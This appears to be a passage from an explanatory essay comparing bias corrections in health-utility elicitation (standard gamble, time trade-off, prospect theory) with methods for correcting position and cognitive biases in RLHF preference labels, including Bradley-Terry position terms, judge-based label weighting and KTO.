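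van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, tested whether corrected gambles match the time trade-off. They analyzed answers from 43 healthy people about six states of rheumatoid arthritis, and tried three versions of the correction because nobody knows for certain what people take as their starting point. An answer of 0.90 becomes 0.65 if people start from the condition, as in the formula above. It becomes 0.71 if they start from death and see every outcome as a gain, and 0.83 if they start from full health and see every outcome as a loss.

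The version that treats everything as a gain matched the time trade-off best. The 2001 formula gave lower values than the time trade-off, although the difference was borderline (p = 0.05). But van Osch and colleagues consider the 2001 formula the best supported in theory, partly because they told people to imagine the condition as their present state. They conclude that the time trade-off values are too high. This is plausible because discounting distant years is the only error that would lower those values, and they found little evidence of it. But if a mismatch could mean that either method is wrong, comparing the two can't validate the correction.

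To find an outside standard, Doctor and colleagues pooled 27 studies that also used rating scales. A rating depends on which other health states people rate, but Doctor and colleagues expected this error to vary between studies and mostly average out. Standard gamble values exceeded the ratings by 0.23 standard deviations. Correcting for probability weighting alone reduced the gap to 0.09, and the full 2001 correction reduced it to 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.05). Time trade-off values agreed with the ratings without correction.

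This supports the correction more strongly than the arthritis study does, and it suggests that the errors in the time trade-off largely cancel. The evidence still depends on the ratings having no consistent bias of their own, and Doctor and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule one out.

### Average corrections and individual people

Doctor and colleagues corrected each study's average instead of each person's answer, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose one person answers 0.80 and another answers 1.00. Correcting their average of 0.90 gives 0.65. Correcting each answer first gives 0.51 and 1.00, which average 0.76. Doctor and colleagues consider the problem small because most of the averages had low standard errors. However, the size of the problem depends on how much individual answers vary, and a large study can have a low standard error even when they vary widely.

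Another objection to correcting each person separately is that the standard parameters describe a typical person. Lipman and colleagues measured loss aversion in each of the 97 students they analyzed. The median was 2, close to the standard 2.25, but the middle half of the students ranged from 1.00 to 3.52, and 12 students gave gains more weight than losses. With the standard probability weights, an answer of 0.90 should become 0.81 for a student whose loss aversion is 1.00 and 0.54 for one whose loss aversion is 3.52. The standard parameters would give both of them 0.65.

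When Lipman and colleagues used each student's own measurements, the gap between the gamble and the time trade-off shrank and was no longer significant for any of the three states. For the mildest state, the values became 0.506 for the gamble and 0.492 for the time trade-off. When they instead fitted standard curves to the students' answers, the gamble values stayed about 0.1 higher. The exact shape of the probability weights seems to matter, so a correction that borrows a curve from other research may leave much of the bias.

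Agreement between the methods is also a limited test, because both can be wrong by the same amount. The corrected value of about 0.5 seems very low for a health state with slight problems with walking and everyday activities. The Dutch national value for that state is 0.876, though the students' uncorrected answers were already well below that. Lipman and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on the corrected values. The sessions took about 55 minutes per student, which would be expensive for a developer with thousands of annotators.

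### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

Position is easier to correct in preference data, because a developer can estimate the bias from the choices themselves. The Bradley-Terry model needs one more term:

log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + p × s

As before, s is 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, but the developer now estimates p along with the rewards. Davidson and Beaver described a model with an order effect of this kind in 1977. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply it in *DIAL* to language models that judge answers, with a separate p for each judge so that one judge's preference for the first answer doesn't hide another's preference for the second.

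Developers can estimate the position effect only from data in which the order varies and is recorded. In the earlier example, A's log-odds were 1.8 in first place and 0.2 in second, which is possible only if the reward difference is 1 and the position effect is 0.8. If A had always come first, the developer would have only the 1.8 and couldn't tell how much of it came from position.

Cai and colleagues prove exactly when the data can separate the position effect, p, from the rewards. Pairs don't have to appear in both orders. Suppose annotators see A before B, B before C, and C before A, and the log-odds that the first answer wins are 1.3, 1.3 and −0.2. When the developer adds these up, the rewards cancel, leaving three times the position effect. The total is 2.4, so p is 0.8.

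The method fails if a newer model's answers always come first and an older model's second, because raising p by 1 and lowering all the newer model's rewards by 1 would leave every prediction the same. A developer who randomized the order but didn't store it can't estimate p either.

Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to choices averaged over both orders is not an exact substitute for including a position term. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, B's is 1 higher than C's, and being shown first adds 2. After averaging, the A-B and B-C differences each appear as 0.45, so the A-C difference should be 0.90, but the averaged choices between A and C imply 1.05. No single set of rewards fits all three comparisons, whereas the model with a position term fits them exactly.

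The position term assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every pair, which may be wrong if people rely on position more when answers are long. A developer could let p depend on length, but this would require more data. Cai and colleagues also don't include a position term for the human comparisons they use to bring the model judges closer to human preferences, so a bias in those comparisons would become part of the target.

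### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct labels without any record of how the developer collected them. They use the version of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the reward difference by a reliability coefficient, written here as t:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−t × (r(A) − r(B))))

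Developers usually give every label the same t. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then calculate t for each label. In their main experiment the formula was

t = 1/(1 + exp(−30 × (0.40 − D)))

A label with a 20% chance of bias keeps almost its full weight (0.998). At 40% the weight is 0.5, and at 50% it is only 0.05. When the weight, t, is close to 0, the model predicts an even split whatever the rewards are, so the label hardly affects training.

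The judge's assessment depends on both the situation and the answer the annotator chose. In a well-known problem, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most then rate it more probable that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If an annotator avoids this mistake, the label is valuable and the method keeps it. In a smaller experiment, a version based only on whether the situation invited bias did no better than ordinary training.

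For the main experiment, the researchers removed stereotyping from a published test of biases, which left 29. They paired a correct answer to each question with one showing the bias, and simulated the labels. In the standard setting, three times as many labels favored the biased answer as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small language model. Before this training, Mistral 7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

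| Biased labels for each sound one | Correct after training with fixed weights | Correct after training with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With fixed weights and three biased labels for every unbiased one, the best-fitting reward for the biased answer is higher than the reward for the unbiased answer by ln(3), or about 1.10. Reinforcement learning then led the model to choose the biased answer almost every time, though only 75% of the labels favored it. Adjusting the weights prevented this, and the trained model also did better than before training. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

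The gain came mainly from the judge. In the three-to-one setting, the labels favored the wrong answer on every question, so the reward model couldn't have learned from them which answer was correct. On a separate set of validation questions, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Choosing the other answer in each pair would have been right more often than the trained model was on its test questions. The advantage of training is that the finished model works without the judge.

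Results for individual biases support this interpretation. For all 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with fixed-weight training. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also corrected the judge, using 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse its verdicts where they were consistently backward.

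Horter and colleagues show results for each bias in a chart but give no separate number for framing in the text. Their smaller dataset covers eight biases, none of which is framing. The 67.6% is an average over many kinds of error, so it can't be used to estimate how well the method corrects framed labels.

Framing is probably harder to detect. The judge's input is the prompt, the two answers and the choice, so it can't detect the influence of an instruction or layout that the row doesn't contain. Even when the row includes the frame, the choice may look sensible. An annotator who prefers surgery after reading survival figures has made no visible mistake, since many people would prefer it after reading mortality figures too. Detecting a framing effect requires comparing choices made under both wordings, but the judge evaluates one label at a time.

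### Why KTO doesn't correct framed labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced the training method KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) in 2024, and Horter and colleagues cite it among work on modeling distortions in feedback. KTO uses prospect theory, but not to correct preference data in the way that the 2001 correction adjusts standard gamble responses.

KTO uses prospect theory to determine how strongly a label changes the language model. Each answer is labeled desirable or undesirable, and the training objective treats it as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. The larger the gain or loss already is, the less a further increase matters. A developer can also give undesirable answers more weight than desirable ones.

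The medical correction uses what someone said to estimate what they would have said without the bias, whereas KTO takes the label as given. If an annotator marks good surgical advice as undesirable because it mentions that 10 of 100 patients die, KTO makes that advice less likely. Giving undesirable answers extra weight would strengthen the error. KTO is given no information about the wording the annotator saw or how the same annotator would have judged the advice if it had said that 90 survive.

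### Correcting toward what?

Every correction needs a standard for the unbiased answer. Position effects have an easy standard. When software assigns the order, a response's position is unrelated to its quality, so the developer can set the position term to zero. For the Linda problem, probability theory provides the standard.

It is less clear whether standard gamble values should be corrected for loss aversion. Bleichrodt regards loss aversion as a bias that should not influence which treatments a health service funds. Lipman and colleagues do not claim that it is irrational, and correct for it only to see whether the two methods then agree. A patient may dread losing the health they still have, and that dread may be part of what the illness is like for them. If so, correcting for loss aversion would remove something the patient cares about from the value.

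Horter and colleagues recognize a similar danger of paternalism in letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. This defense is convincing for errors of logic, but researchers still disagree about whether responding to a frame is an error.

In the earlier example of surgery and radiation, the difference in reward was 1.10 with survival figures and 0.32 with mortality figures. A developer who recorded the wording can estimate both as precisely as the budget allows, but cannot tell from the data whether the corrected difference should be 1.10, 0.32 or the midpoint of 0.71. The trial by Armstrong and colleagues, in which people shown both frames chose much like those shown survival alone, might support a figure near 1.10. But to use that result, the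 developer must decide that a choice made with both frames in view is the one that counts. An annotator with no settled view about surgery may also have had no earlier preference for a correction to recover.
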